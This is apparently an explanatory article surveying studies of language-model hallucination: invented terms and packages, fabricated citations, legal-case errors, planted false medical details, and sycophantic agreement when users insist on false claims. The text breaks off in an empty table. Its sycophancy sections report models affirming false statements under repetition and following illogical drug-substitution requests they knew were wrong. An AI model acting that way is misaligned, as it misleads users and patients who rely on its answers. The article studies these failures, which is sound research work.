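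### Whether it exists and what it means

On the full collection, six widely used open models hallucinated in 16.2% of replies when Jung and Gonen asked whether the thing existed, and in 33.4% when they asked what it meant. Rates varied much more between models. Across all question types, Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated 7.3% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1%, Mistral 7B 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B 73.3%.

The table shows hallucination rates for some of the models on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms.

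| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.5% | 54.6% | 32.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

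Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to make things up when the question assumes that the subject exists. This fits the comparison between the existence and meaning questions but can't be the whole explanation. Asking when a term originated also assumes that it exists, yet Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated less on that question than when asked directly whether the term existed. For the invented names, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly on the existence (29.3%) and meaning (28.6%) questions.

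Jung and Gonen suggest that a question about meaning allows more plausible answers than one about a date or place. The scoring may also contribute, because a reply that a term has no recorded date of origin counts as an abstention, even though it accepts that the term is real. A model has less opportunity to avoid a question about meaning in this way.

The rates also leave out false claims in replies that counted as abstentions. Jung and Gonen read 64 such replies and found that 23 made specific claims about related subjects. Eleven of those 23 (17% of the 64) contained something false.

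### Size, reasoning and specialist training

In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination about invented names mostly fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. When asked where a named event took place, the 14-billion-parameter model hallucinated 16.1% of the time and the 32-billion one 43.1%. Llama 3 70B also did worse than the 8-billion version on most question types. Larger models therefore don't always hallucinate less, but these results come from only two families and don't show why the largest versions did worse.

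Models trained to reason step by step usually recognised that an invented term did not exist when asked directly, but often answered other questions about it. GPT-OSS 20B hallucinated less at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one, but the medium results may leave out harder cases. Jung and Gonen counted only replies that reached a final answer, and at higher settings the model often ran out of space before finishing. The study did not compare the reasoning models with otherwise identical versions without that training.

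Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, hallucinated about invented medical terms 47.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the general model. BioMistral hallucinated 76.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the general Mistral model. On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM hallucinated 89.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the general Mistral. A model can learn a subject's vocabulary from further training and still not know which terms are real.

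### How well invented subjects represent rare ones

Jung and Gonen tested whether invented subjects can stand in for rare ones. They asked eight models about real terms and names that were either rare (at most 15 matches in the Dolma corpus) or common (at least 500), and calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of item. Abstention rates on invented subjects correlated at 0.755 with those on rare subjects, but at only 0.322 with those on common ones.

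This is good evidence that models treat rare and invented subjects similarly. The ways in which they abstained were also similar, such as admitting uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typing error. But a correlation between abstention rates has several limits:

- Two rates can rise and fall together while one stays much higher, so a 30% rate on invented subjects doesn't imply a 30% rate on rare ones.
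- The 64 settings come from only eight models, and a generally cautious model will abstain more on both rare and invented subjects.
- If models seldom abstain on common subjects, there is little variation to correlate, which could account for part of the lower figure.
- Abstention rates don't show how often a model's answers about rare subjects are right.

General caution explains some of the best scores. The models that abstained most on invented subjects also tended to abstain more on real ones. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest hallucination rate among the six models in *PhantomBench*, declined 83% of the answerable Wikipedia questions in *HalluLens*.

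Bang and colleagues also tested invented subjects. They made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by recombining parts of real names, and checked them against reference databases. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and discarded any that turned up in a web search. In one prompt they asked for information about the animal "Penapis lusitanica", and in another about a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse.

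All 13 models treated the recombined names as real more often than the invented businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 65.9% of the recombined names and 18.7% of the others, Llama 3.1 405B accepted 11.5% and 2.3%, and Mistral 7B accepted 94.7% and 78.0%. This is likely because an invented Latin name has the same form as thousands of real species names, most of which appear in few documents. The model therefore has little basis for distinguishing a rare real species from an invented one.

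### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries. In Dasu and colleagues' study, the requests named packages that don't exist. Models also make up package names when answering ordinary programming questions that contain no false assumptions.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on about 40,000 Python and JavaScript questions. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. An earlier study by Spracklen and others used the same questions on models from 2023 and 2024 and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

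The ranking of models depends on the measure, as with other hallucination rates. Invented packages made up 5.0% of the packages GPT-5.4-mini mentioned, the highest share of any model tested, but only 2.2% of its replies contained one, the lowest share. It produced no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

Package names are hard to check because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in the code that uses it. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper therefore counted some correct code as hallucination. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's measured hallucination rate by about a fifth.

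The five models invented 2,282 different package names, including 104 that all five produced. These 104 are less than 5% of the invented names but account for 42% of the times a model mentioned a nonexistent package. Just over half of them differ from a real package name by a single edit, such as one added or missing letter. Churilov took only one reply per question from each model, so the study doesn't show how often a model would repeat a name if asked the same question again.

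The shared names don't fit the idea that models invent names at random when they know nothing. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often call a package by an informal name, and that several models learned the same wrong name from them. If so, the cause is training text that repeats a misleading name, rather than a lack of text. Models may also extend a naming pattern to cases where it doesn't apply. Churilov did not test either explanation against the training data. On prompts from real chats, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that newer models mostly invented one-off names, which fits random guessing better.

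Repeated names are a security risk because an attacker can register one and wait for programmers to install it. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

### Odd strings

Some strings, known as glitch tokens, confuse a model because of how it splits text into tokens. When researchers asked an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, about "TheNitrome", it replied that curry is a type of dish. With a space added, as "The Nitrome", it correctly described a game studio. The usual explanation is that the string has its own entry in the model's vocabulary but hardly ever appeared in training, so the model never learned how to handle it. The training data had too little text containing the token, rather than too little about the subject, since the model could describe the studio once the space was added. Few users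 are likely to type such a string by accident.

### Whether web search solves the problem

Web search can make up for a lack of training text about a subject. Jung and Gonen concede that the latest versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search the web before answering, and that this helps them abstain in many cases. A search for an invented term usually finds nothing, which is a strong hint that the term doesn't exist.

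They give three reasons why the problem remains. A search for a rare real term may return a few results, but a model that knows little about the subject may still misuse them. Searches in languages other than English may find too little, so the model declines to answer questions about real things. And some organisations can't allow searches because of privacy, security or cost, including some in health care and national security, where errors can do the most harm.

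Mallen and colleagues tested retrieval, in which software finds relevant text and adds it to the prompt, by giving models a single Wikipedia passage with each question. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, a small model with retrieval did better than the best GPT-3 model without it. On popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate, because the passage led them to wrong answers on questions they had answered correctly without it. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on the number of relevant training documents but did not eliminate the dependence.

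Retrieval also cut the share of invented Python package names from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). A program could check each name against the public registry, which lists every real package, before showing the code to the user. Most rare subjects, such as a minor botanist or a local festival, have no such complete list, and a search that finds nothing doesn't show that they never existed.

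## Requests for exact facts and references

Package names, dates, case citations and quotations are exact strings, so an answer is wrong if any part of it is wrong. Changing one letter of a package name, for example, gives the name of a different package or of no package at all. There are many acceptable ways to summarise what a journal article found, but the article has only one volume number. That number is arbitrary, so a model can't work it out as it could 17 × 23, and in a closed-book question it has no document to copy the number from.

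### Invented references

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers on subjects such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. The papers contained 636 references. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, report that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. They then tested what increases the share of invented references.

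In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, each with at least 20 references. The reviews covered three mental disorders: major depression, which has a vast literature; binge eating disorder, which has a smaller one; and body dysmorphic disorder, which has the smallest. For each disorder, they requested a general overview and a review of the evidence on digital treatments. They then looked up all 176 references in several databases.

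| Review | Invented | Real, with every detail right |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, general | 1 of 35 (3%) | 26 of 35 (74%) |
| Depression, digital treatments | 3 of 33 (9%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Binge eating, general | 6 of 36 (17%) | 18 of 36 (50%) |
| Binge eating, digital treatments | 11 of 24 (46%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Body dysmorphic, general | 10 of 31 (32%) | 3 of 31 (10%) |
| Body dysmorphic, digital treatments | 4 of 17 (24%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
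| All six | 35 of 176 (20%) | 77 of 176 (44%) |

Every prompt asked for references, so all the answers had to be equally exact. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression but 28% to 29% on the other two disorders, which suggests that the amount of published work on a topic matters a great deal.

The narrower topic had a less consistent effect. Across all three disorders, GPT-4o invented 24% of references in the specialised reviews and 17% in the general ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was clear only for binge eating disorder. Asking for 20 references may have contributed, since only about a dozen trials have tested digital treatments for that disorder, compared with more than 100 for depression. Body dysmorphic disorder has even fewer trials, but GPT-4o gave only 17 references for it.

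The main weakness is that each prompt produced only one review. The statistical tests treated references in the same review as independent, but a model that has started describing imaginary trials may continue, so the tests overstate the certainty of the results. The result for depression is the most credible, since both of its reviews had fewer invented references than any of the other four.

Checking that a link works does not reliably expose an invented reference. GPT-4o supplied a DOI, the permanent code that links to an article, for 33 of the 35 invented references. Of those DOIs, 21 led to real but unrelated articles.

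*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) examined references in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. It found that 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok did not exist, including some to imaginary randomised trials and guideline updates. The paper's figures imply that about 69% of the GPT references and 74% of the Grok references contained an error when smaller mistakes are counted too. The rates of nonexistent references are higher than the 18% Walters and Wilder found for GPT-4 in 2023, but this doesn't show that models have become worse, because neurocritical care is a narrow specialty and Walters and Wilder chose mostly broad subjects.

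### How errors add up in a reference

Suppose a reference has five fields (authors, title, journal, year and DOI) and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole reference is right about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If the fields are always either all right or all wrong, the figure is 90%, and if no reference has more than one error, it is 50%.

Independence is unrealistic because the fields belong together. A model that has seen a reference many times can reproduce all of it, while one that confuses two articles may get the year, volume and pages wrong at once. Linardon and colleagues' data show how large the difference can be. Among the real references, these were the shares with an error in each field:

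| Field | Wrong |
|---|---|
| Authors | 15% |
| Journal | 15% |
| Title | 16% |
| Year | 23% |
| Issue | 28% |
| Volume | 30% |
| Pages | 30% |
| DOI | 38% |

If these errors were independent, only about 10% of the real references would be free of them, but 55% were. The errors therefore cluster heavily in the same references, and multiplying the reliability rates of the individual fields together can make a model look much worse than it is.

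### Different questions about the same court cases

Researchers need to ask several kinds of question about the same things to separate the effect of the kind of answer requested from the effect of the subject. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues did this in *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), sampling 5,000 cases from each of three levels of US federal court. They put 14 kinds of question about the cases to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. On questions with a checkable answer, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. These models are long out of date, so the comparisons between questions are now more useful than the rates.

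The table shows GPT-4's results for Supreme Court cases. The last two rows come from samples of only 100 cases.

| Question | Answer required | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | Court name, evident from the prompt | 0% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | One of two options | 45% |
| What is the citation? | Exact string | 69% |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | Name | 80% |
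| What is a quotation from the opinion? | Exact words | 85% |
| What is the core legal question? | Free text | at least 57% |
| What is the central holding? | Free text | at least 60% |

GPT-4 had a lower error rate on the two-option question than on the request for a citation, largely because a guess between "affirm" and "reverse" is right half the time. Its 45% error rate on that question implies that it answered only about 10% of the cases correctly without guessing. A guessed citation is hardly ever right, so the 69% error rate on citations implies that GPT-4 answered up to 31% correctly without guessing. Some of that 31% may be abstentions, which Dahl and colleagues did not count as hallucinations.

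Having more possible answers matters less when guessing is already difficult. When Dahl and colleagues asked GPT-4 which court had decided a case, it was wrong 49% of the time for the 13 appeals courts and 83% of the time for the 94 district courts. Random guessing would be wrong 92% and 99% of the time, so the larger number of district courts explains little of the gap. GPT-4 probably knew less about the district courts' cases.

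Prominence also mattered within the Supreme Court. Three of the four models hallucinated much less often on the most prominent tenth of cases, measured by their place in the citation network. The models did best on cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones. When they named the wrong author, some tended to name the best-known justices, as one would expect if models fill gaps in knowledge with common names. PaLM 2 tended to name Justice McLean, which is harder to explain because he is better known for his dissents.

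The free-text results suggest that open-ended questions are not clearly safer. Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for these questions, so they asked each one twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. This method misses errors that the model repeated, so the rates are minimums. GPT-4 still contradicted itself on the central holding in 60% of cases.

In the quotation task, the rest of the prompt can strongly affect the result. For district court cases, GPT-3.5 had a hallucination rate of 0% when Dahl and colleagues simply asked for a quotation and 100% when they first gave three example questions with answers. GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have been able to quote every case correctly with one prompt and none with the other. It probably declined to answer the simple request, then imitated the examples when it was given them. Dahl and colleagues describe abstentions as generally rare and find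 no substantial difference between the two kinds of prompt, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

### Supplied text, recall and reasoning

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of tasks. They gave 10,923 prompts to 14 models, split each reply into claims or items, and checked these automatically. The table shows the share of unsupported items in two models' replies, excluding refusals.

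| Task | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a supplied text | 3% | 2% |
| Name packages in Python code | 4% | 6% |
| Simplify a supplied text | 5% | 8% |
| Write a biography | 13% | 35% |
| Give references for a false claim | 33% | 56% |
| Count and list the items that meet a condition | 63% | 69% |
| Answer yes or no and justify it | 86% | 87% |

Giving a model a text to work from helps, but the model can still misread it. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 errors in summaries by the better models and found that 83% came from mishandling the text and 17% from introducing a fact from outside it.

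The highest hallucination rates come from questions that need only a "yes" or "no". One group was about whether numbers such as 7411 are prime, and others were about flight connections and senators' home states and colleges. The correct answer was always "yes" in the first group and always "no" in the others, so a model that tended to give the opposite answer would fail nearly every time. The prime-number and flight errors are failures of reasoning, and current models would probably make far fewer of them. Still, they show that asking for a short answer doesn't necessarily prevent hallucination, and that having a rule to work from doesn't help if the model applies it badly.

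The rates for references are hard to interpret because every prompt asked for support for a false claim, such as that chloroquine cures coronavirus. The right response was to refuse, which GPT-4 did about half the time. The 33% rate therefore reflects both the request for exact references and the false claim in the prompt.

Ravichander and colleagues also searched large text collections for the source of the errors. Of 73 package names that OLMo invented, 28 (38%) appeared in its training text. Some were names of files inside someone's own project, or of packages listed under a different name in the registry. This supports Churilov's suggestion that models pick up misleading names from real text.

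The models also gave wrong colleges for US senators even though the right information was commonly available in the text collection. A lack of training text may still be the cause, because the test counted the information as available if just one Wikipedia article gave the right college, while the facts that models answer reliably appear in thousands of documents.

### Closed-book accuracy in late 2026

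*AA-Omniscience* is well suited to tracking progress because it records wrong answers and abstentions separately. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstentions don't lower it. When Jackson and colleagues introduced the test in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, reported that the best net score in April 2026 was 33, held by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 in the company's results.

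In October the company removed questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the revised test with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The published accuracies, net scores and hallucination rates make it possible to work out how often some of the models were wrong:

| Model | Test date | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Selective risk |
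|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Revised test | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised test | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

These figures are rounded, and the selective risk treats partly right answers as abstentions.

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model on the revised test, but it gives nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Both models got the same questions, so asking for exact facts need not lead to many false answers if the model declines when it doesn't know. But abstaining can also mean fewer correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, with wrong answers making up 4% of its replies that were not correct, but it is not among the top three for net score, so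 it can't have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

Developers' own tests show similar results. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the model's results on 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult factual questions. Without web search, the model answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong.

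*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), another widely used test, reduces OpenAI's SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, with near-duplicates removed and faulty answers corrected. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score at the time, 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines a model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the questions it attempted.

The research institute Epoch AI now tells models to guess on this test, so its recent scores no longer measure how often models would choose to guess and can't be read as ordinary hallucination rates. Epoch began adding the instruction in August 2026 because models differed so much in their willingness to answer. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. The instruction cut abstentions from 15% to under 1% on average across the models that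 Epoch retested, so the scores now measure how much models know when they have to guess.

None of these results shows what happens when a chatbot can search the web. Google's FACTS tests include one set of questions without search and another with it. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists the accuracy of three models from 2025:

| Model | Closed-book questions | Search questions |
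|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The gap between the best and worst model shrinks from 46 points to 11, as one would expect if search makes up for what a model doesn't remember. But the two sets contain different questions, so the improvement doesn't directly measure the effect of search. The table also doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. Claude Opus 4.5's low closed-book score may be partly due to abstentions, since the related Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of Epoch's questions when it wasn't told to guess.

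### Exactness, rarity and ease of checking

"What is the capital of France?" requires an exact answer, but hardly any current model would get it wrong, so the claim that factual prompts cause hallucination needs qualifying. The evidence that rare subjects lead to errors is stronger than the evidence that requests for exact answers do, because in both the depression reviews and the prominent court cases the error rate changed while the kind of answer stayed the same.

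Asking for an exact answer probably causes some errors by itself, because lucky guesses are less likely than on yes-or-no questions and a nearly right answer counts as wrong. In Linardon and colleagues' references, the DOI was wrong more than twice as often as the title of the same article, but exactness probably isn't the only reason. Many reference lists omit DOIs, so the training text probably contains a given DOI less often than the title. A reference also counted as real only if its title and authors closely matched an actual publication, which limited the errors in those two fields.

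Errors in exact answers are also easier to find. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, restricts the test to short questions with one answer because checking dozens of claims in a long reply is hard. It leaves open whether accuracy on short questions carries over to longer replies. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) asks for a name, number or term because a model could guess a yes-or-no answer. Both choices are sensible, but as a result the best-measured error rates come from the questions where errors are most visible. Charlotin's database of court decisions has the same bias toward visible errors.

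Some tests also select their questions for difficulty. The original SimpleQA used questions that were hard for GPT-4, and later filtering for *SimpleQA Verified* favoured questions that were hard for newer models. A 40% error rate on such a test doesn't mean that models get 40% of everyday factual questions wrong.

A better experiment would ask for the same fact in several ways to keep its rarity constant. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) does this by asking a model to complete the original sentence, answer from memory or pick from a list of options. Theամount of context varies, as does how closely the wording matches the source. The paper argues that recall is the main bottleneck because models often fail to retrieve facts they have stored. If so, models answer some exact questions falsely because they struggle to produce the answer unaided, even though they learned it in training.

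## False premises, pressure and adversarial wording

A prompt can also lead a model away from something it learned in training. Researchers call three rather different ways of doing this "adversarial". The first is to include a false detail in the question, such as a blood test that doesn't exist. The second is to pressure the model, for example by insisting that a false claim is true or by demanding a short answer. The third is to have a program reword a question many times until one version produces a false answer. People can include a false detail by mistake, and they often apply pressure because they believe what they are saying, but an automated search requires someone who wants the model to fail.

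### False details planted in the question

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 descriptions of imaginary patients, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They gave these to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a reply elaborated on the invented detail. Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%.

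According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds*, they then added a one-sentence warning at the start of the prompt that the information might be inaccurate. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%.

Omar and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token, to zero. This made no significant difference, which suggests that accepting the invented detail was usually the models' most probable reply rather than an unlucky random choice.

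A lack of training text explains part of this, as it does for invented species names, but it can't explain the effect of the warning. GPT-4o had the same training and read the same descriptions in both conditions, yet with the warning it stopped elaborating in at least 30 of every 100 cases. In those cases it must have had some information that cast doubt on the description, which it used only when warned. The figures don't show how often the warning also makes a model treat real details as doubtful, which would matter to a doctor whose patient has a rare disease.

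*PhantomBench* found a similar difference between asking whether an invented thing exists and asking what it means. An informal test, ademolabalogun's (2026) *I Tried to Trick 7 AI Models With Fake Facts*, suggests the same. It gave seven models 20 invented historical facts and 20 real ones, asked whether each was true or false, and reported that the models didn't accept the invented ones. One person's test of 40 statements is weak evidence, but the contrast with the medical study makes sense, because a request to check a statement implies that it may be false, while a model asked for advice about a patient has to raise the problem without that cue.

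Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which name something that doesn't exist. They sorted the errors by severity, because a clinician who acts on an invented treatment protocol could do far more harm than one who looks for an invented article. Two models with equal hallucination rates may therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

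A model can correctly reject a false premise and still make false claims in the rest of its reply. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots in 2026 about false claims in circulation, including one that Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. A test that checked only whether the model corrected the premise would have passed this reply. The example also shows that web search can supply a model with false text.

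### Are planted details realistic?

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of tests like these, classifies the study by Omar and colleagues as one that does not mimic real-world use, because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. That describes the design fairly, but a model can receive the same text when nobody means to mislead it, as when a tired doctor misspells a test or a patient misremembers the name of a diagnosis.

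The criticism applies more strongly to using the 66% as an estimate of everyday risk. If one medical prompt in 100 contained a nonexistent detail and models elaborated on 66% of those, this kind of error would affect 0.66% of medical prompts. Calculating the real figure requires knowing how often such details occur.

### Leading questions about health

In an audit for *BMJ Open*, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) and had two experts rate the 250 answers. The experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to HealthDay (2026).

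BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* explains that an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson towards ineffective treatment or harm. The raters also considered completeness and false balance, so an answer could count as problematic without containing a false statement, and the share of problematic answers is not a hallucination rate.

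Open-ended prompts, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, and closed prompts, which often had one correct answer, produced the other nine. A list can contain more errors than a single answer, and a request for one can also contain a false premise. If someone asks for the best supplements for a condition that no supplement helps, every item on the list will be wrong.

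The audit provides limited evidence about current chatbots because Tiller and colleagues collected the answers in February 2025, and all five companies have replaced their models since. They also designed the questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. The comparison between open and closed prompts doesn't show how much of the problem came from the leading wording, because the audit didn't include a neutral version of each question.

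The reports of the audit also disagree about Grok. BMJ Group says 29 of its 50 answers (58%) were highly problematic, while ScienceAlert gives 58% as the share that were problematic of either kind. ScienceAlert's version is more likely, because it also lists ChatGPT at 52% and Meta AI at 50%, and these three shares are too high to count only highly problematic answers, of which all five chatbots together gave 49.

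The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. This could reflect the amount of reliable text on each subject. Many publications rebut popular vaccine myths, so the most common answer in the training text is often correct.

### Confident users and short answers

The French company Giskard tests for pressure more directly in a benchmark called Phare, which covers English, French and Spanish. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) reports the first results. In one task, a user mentions a conspiracy theory, urban legend or pseudoscientific claim, and the model should debunk it. Giskard varied how confidently the user introduced the claim. Scores were up to 15% lower with confident openings such as "I'm 100% sure that" or "My teacher told me that" than with tentative ones such as "I've heard that".

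The claim stays the same, so a lack of training text about it can't explain the drop. The confident openings differ in that a teacher's opinion is weak evidence for a claim, while the user's certainty may be no evidence. Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models were less affected by both openings than most models were.

Giskard also told models to keep their answers short, and most of them then became worse at resisting hallucination. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell the most, from 84% to 64%.

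Dora's explanation is that a good rebuttal takes space. A model asked about a treaty that never existed has to say so and perhaps suggest what the user might be thinking of, while a false answer can fit in one sentence. A longer reply has more chances of error, but they matter less when the right reply is a correction. The explanation is plausible, although "There was no such treaty" is also short. Models may treat a request for brevity as a request for an answer without objections.

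These are the largest drops among the models tested, so a typical model lost less. Giskard sells testing and protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses. But *Phare* (2025), the accompanying paper, explains that Giskard has published part of the test set and the code, so others can check the results.

### Sycophancy and missing knowledge

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Dora suggests it may come from reinforcement learning, because people may prefer replies that agree with them.

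A false answer to an insistent user could result from sycophancy or from a lack of knowledge. The simplest way to tell which is to ask the same question neutrally first. If the model answers correctly then but incorrectly under pressure, a lack of knowledge didn't cause the false answer.

*When Helpfulness Backfires* runs a similar test with 50 drugs whose generic and brand names the models had matched almost perfectly in earlier tests. The requests treat the two names as different drugs, for instance by asking for a note telling patients to avoid acetaminophen and take Tylenol instead. Acetaminophen is the drug in Tylenol, so a model that knows this should object. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini followed all 50 requests to replace a generic drug with its own brand. Llama 3 8B followed 47, and Llama 3 70B, the most resistant, followed more than half.

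When the prompt said that the model could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. Permission to refuse contains no information about drugs, so both models must already have had the relevant fact. Neither condition in the training text explains these errors well, because the text contained enough about the drugs and can't have repeated the false advice often. The models seem to have given more weight to carrying out the request than to checking whether it made sense. But the permission hardly helped the Llama models, and GPT-4o still complied with 19 requests.

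In other cases, errors come from both pressure and a lack of knowledge, because the same amount of deference is more likely to lead to a wrong answer when the model knows less. Suppose a model gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the right answer on a well-known subject, but only 3 to 2 on an obscure one. A user insists on the wrong answer, and the model treats this as evidence and divides its odds by four. The odds on the well-known subject fall to 2.25 to 1, so the model still favours the right answer. On the obscure subject they fall to 0.375 to 1, and the model switches to the wrong one.

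Some deference is sensible because users often know better than the model, for example about their own jobs. But repeating a claim adds no evidence. If the model treated each repetition as new evidence and divided the odds by just 1.1 each time, 50 repetitions would take the odds on the well-known subject from 9 to 1 in favour of the right answer to about 13 to 1 against it.

### Fifty repetitions of a false claim

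Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this kind of repetition in a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports*. They wrote 100 false statements, such as that a square has five sides, and repeated each one up to 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will agree and misinform* reports that GPT-3.5 affirmed the false statement most often, in 12.3% of its replies, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet least often, in 0.08%.

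GPT-3.5's agreement rose gradually, from three of the 100 statements at the start to 18 by the fiftieth repetition, according to Inc. Russia. In 34 of the 100 conversations, the model switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement, Financial Express reports. Asking about each statement only once would have missed most of these changes.

In a second experiment, the researchers argued with the models using 33 prompts that ranged from calm disagreement to insults. Later, in new conversations, they showed each model its own false replies and asked it to reconsider. The table combines figures from Digital Trends and Inc. Russia for four of the models.

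| Model | Affirmed when the user repeated the claim | Affirmed when the user argued | False replies later corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.3% | 2.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | under 1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | under 1% | 0.1% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 22.2% | 100% |

Arguing for a claim made most models less likely to agree with it, possibly because an argument signals that the claim is disputed, whereas repetition alone doesn't. DeepSeek-R1 was the exception, but it often replied with sarcasm or satire, which the researchers couldn't always classify reliably. Its 22.2% agreement rate may therefore include some replies that weren't sincere.

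The corrections show that many of these errors didn't come from missing knowledge. GPT-4o identified all its false replies as false outside the conversation that had produced them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its errors, but it had made only four, too few to support any conclusion.

Obscurity still had some effect. Obscure claims made up 18% of the statements but 23.4% of the affirmations, so the models affirmed them about 1.4 times as often as other claims. In *Study*, the university's announcement, Kelley infers that more training data on a topic makes models more resistant to misinformation about it. The result does suggest this, but the estimate is rough because there were only 18 obscure statements, and the researchers did not count how often the subjects appeared in any model's training text.

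### When the user challenges a right answer

Users also apply pressure by questioning an answer. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, researchers challenged four systems' answers to 237 exam questions over three rounds. In the first round, each system changed about a third of its answers. The starting totals below are calculated from the final totals and the number of changed answers.

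| System | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | Right after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
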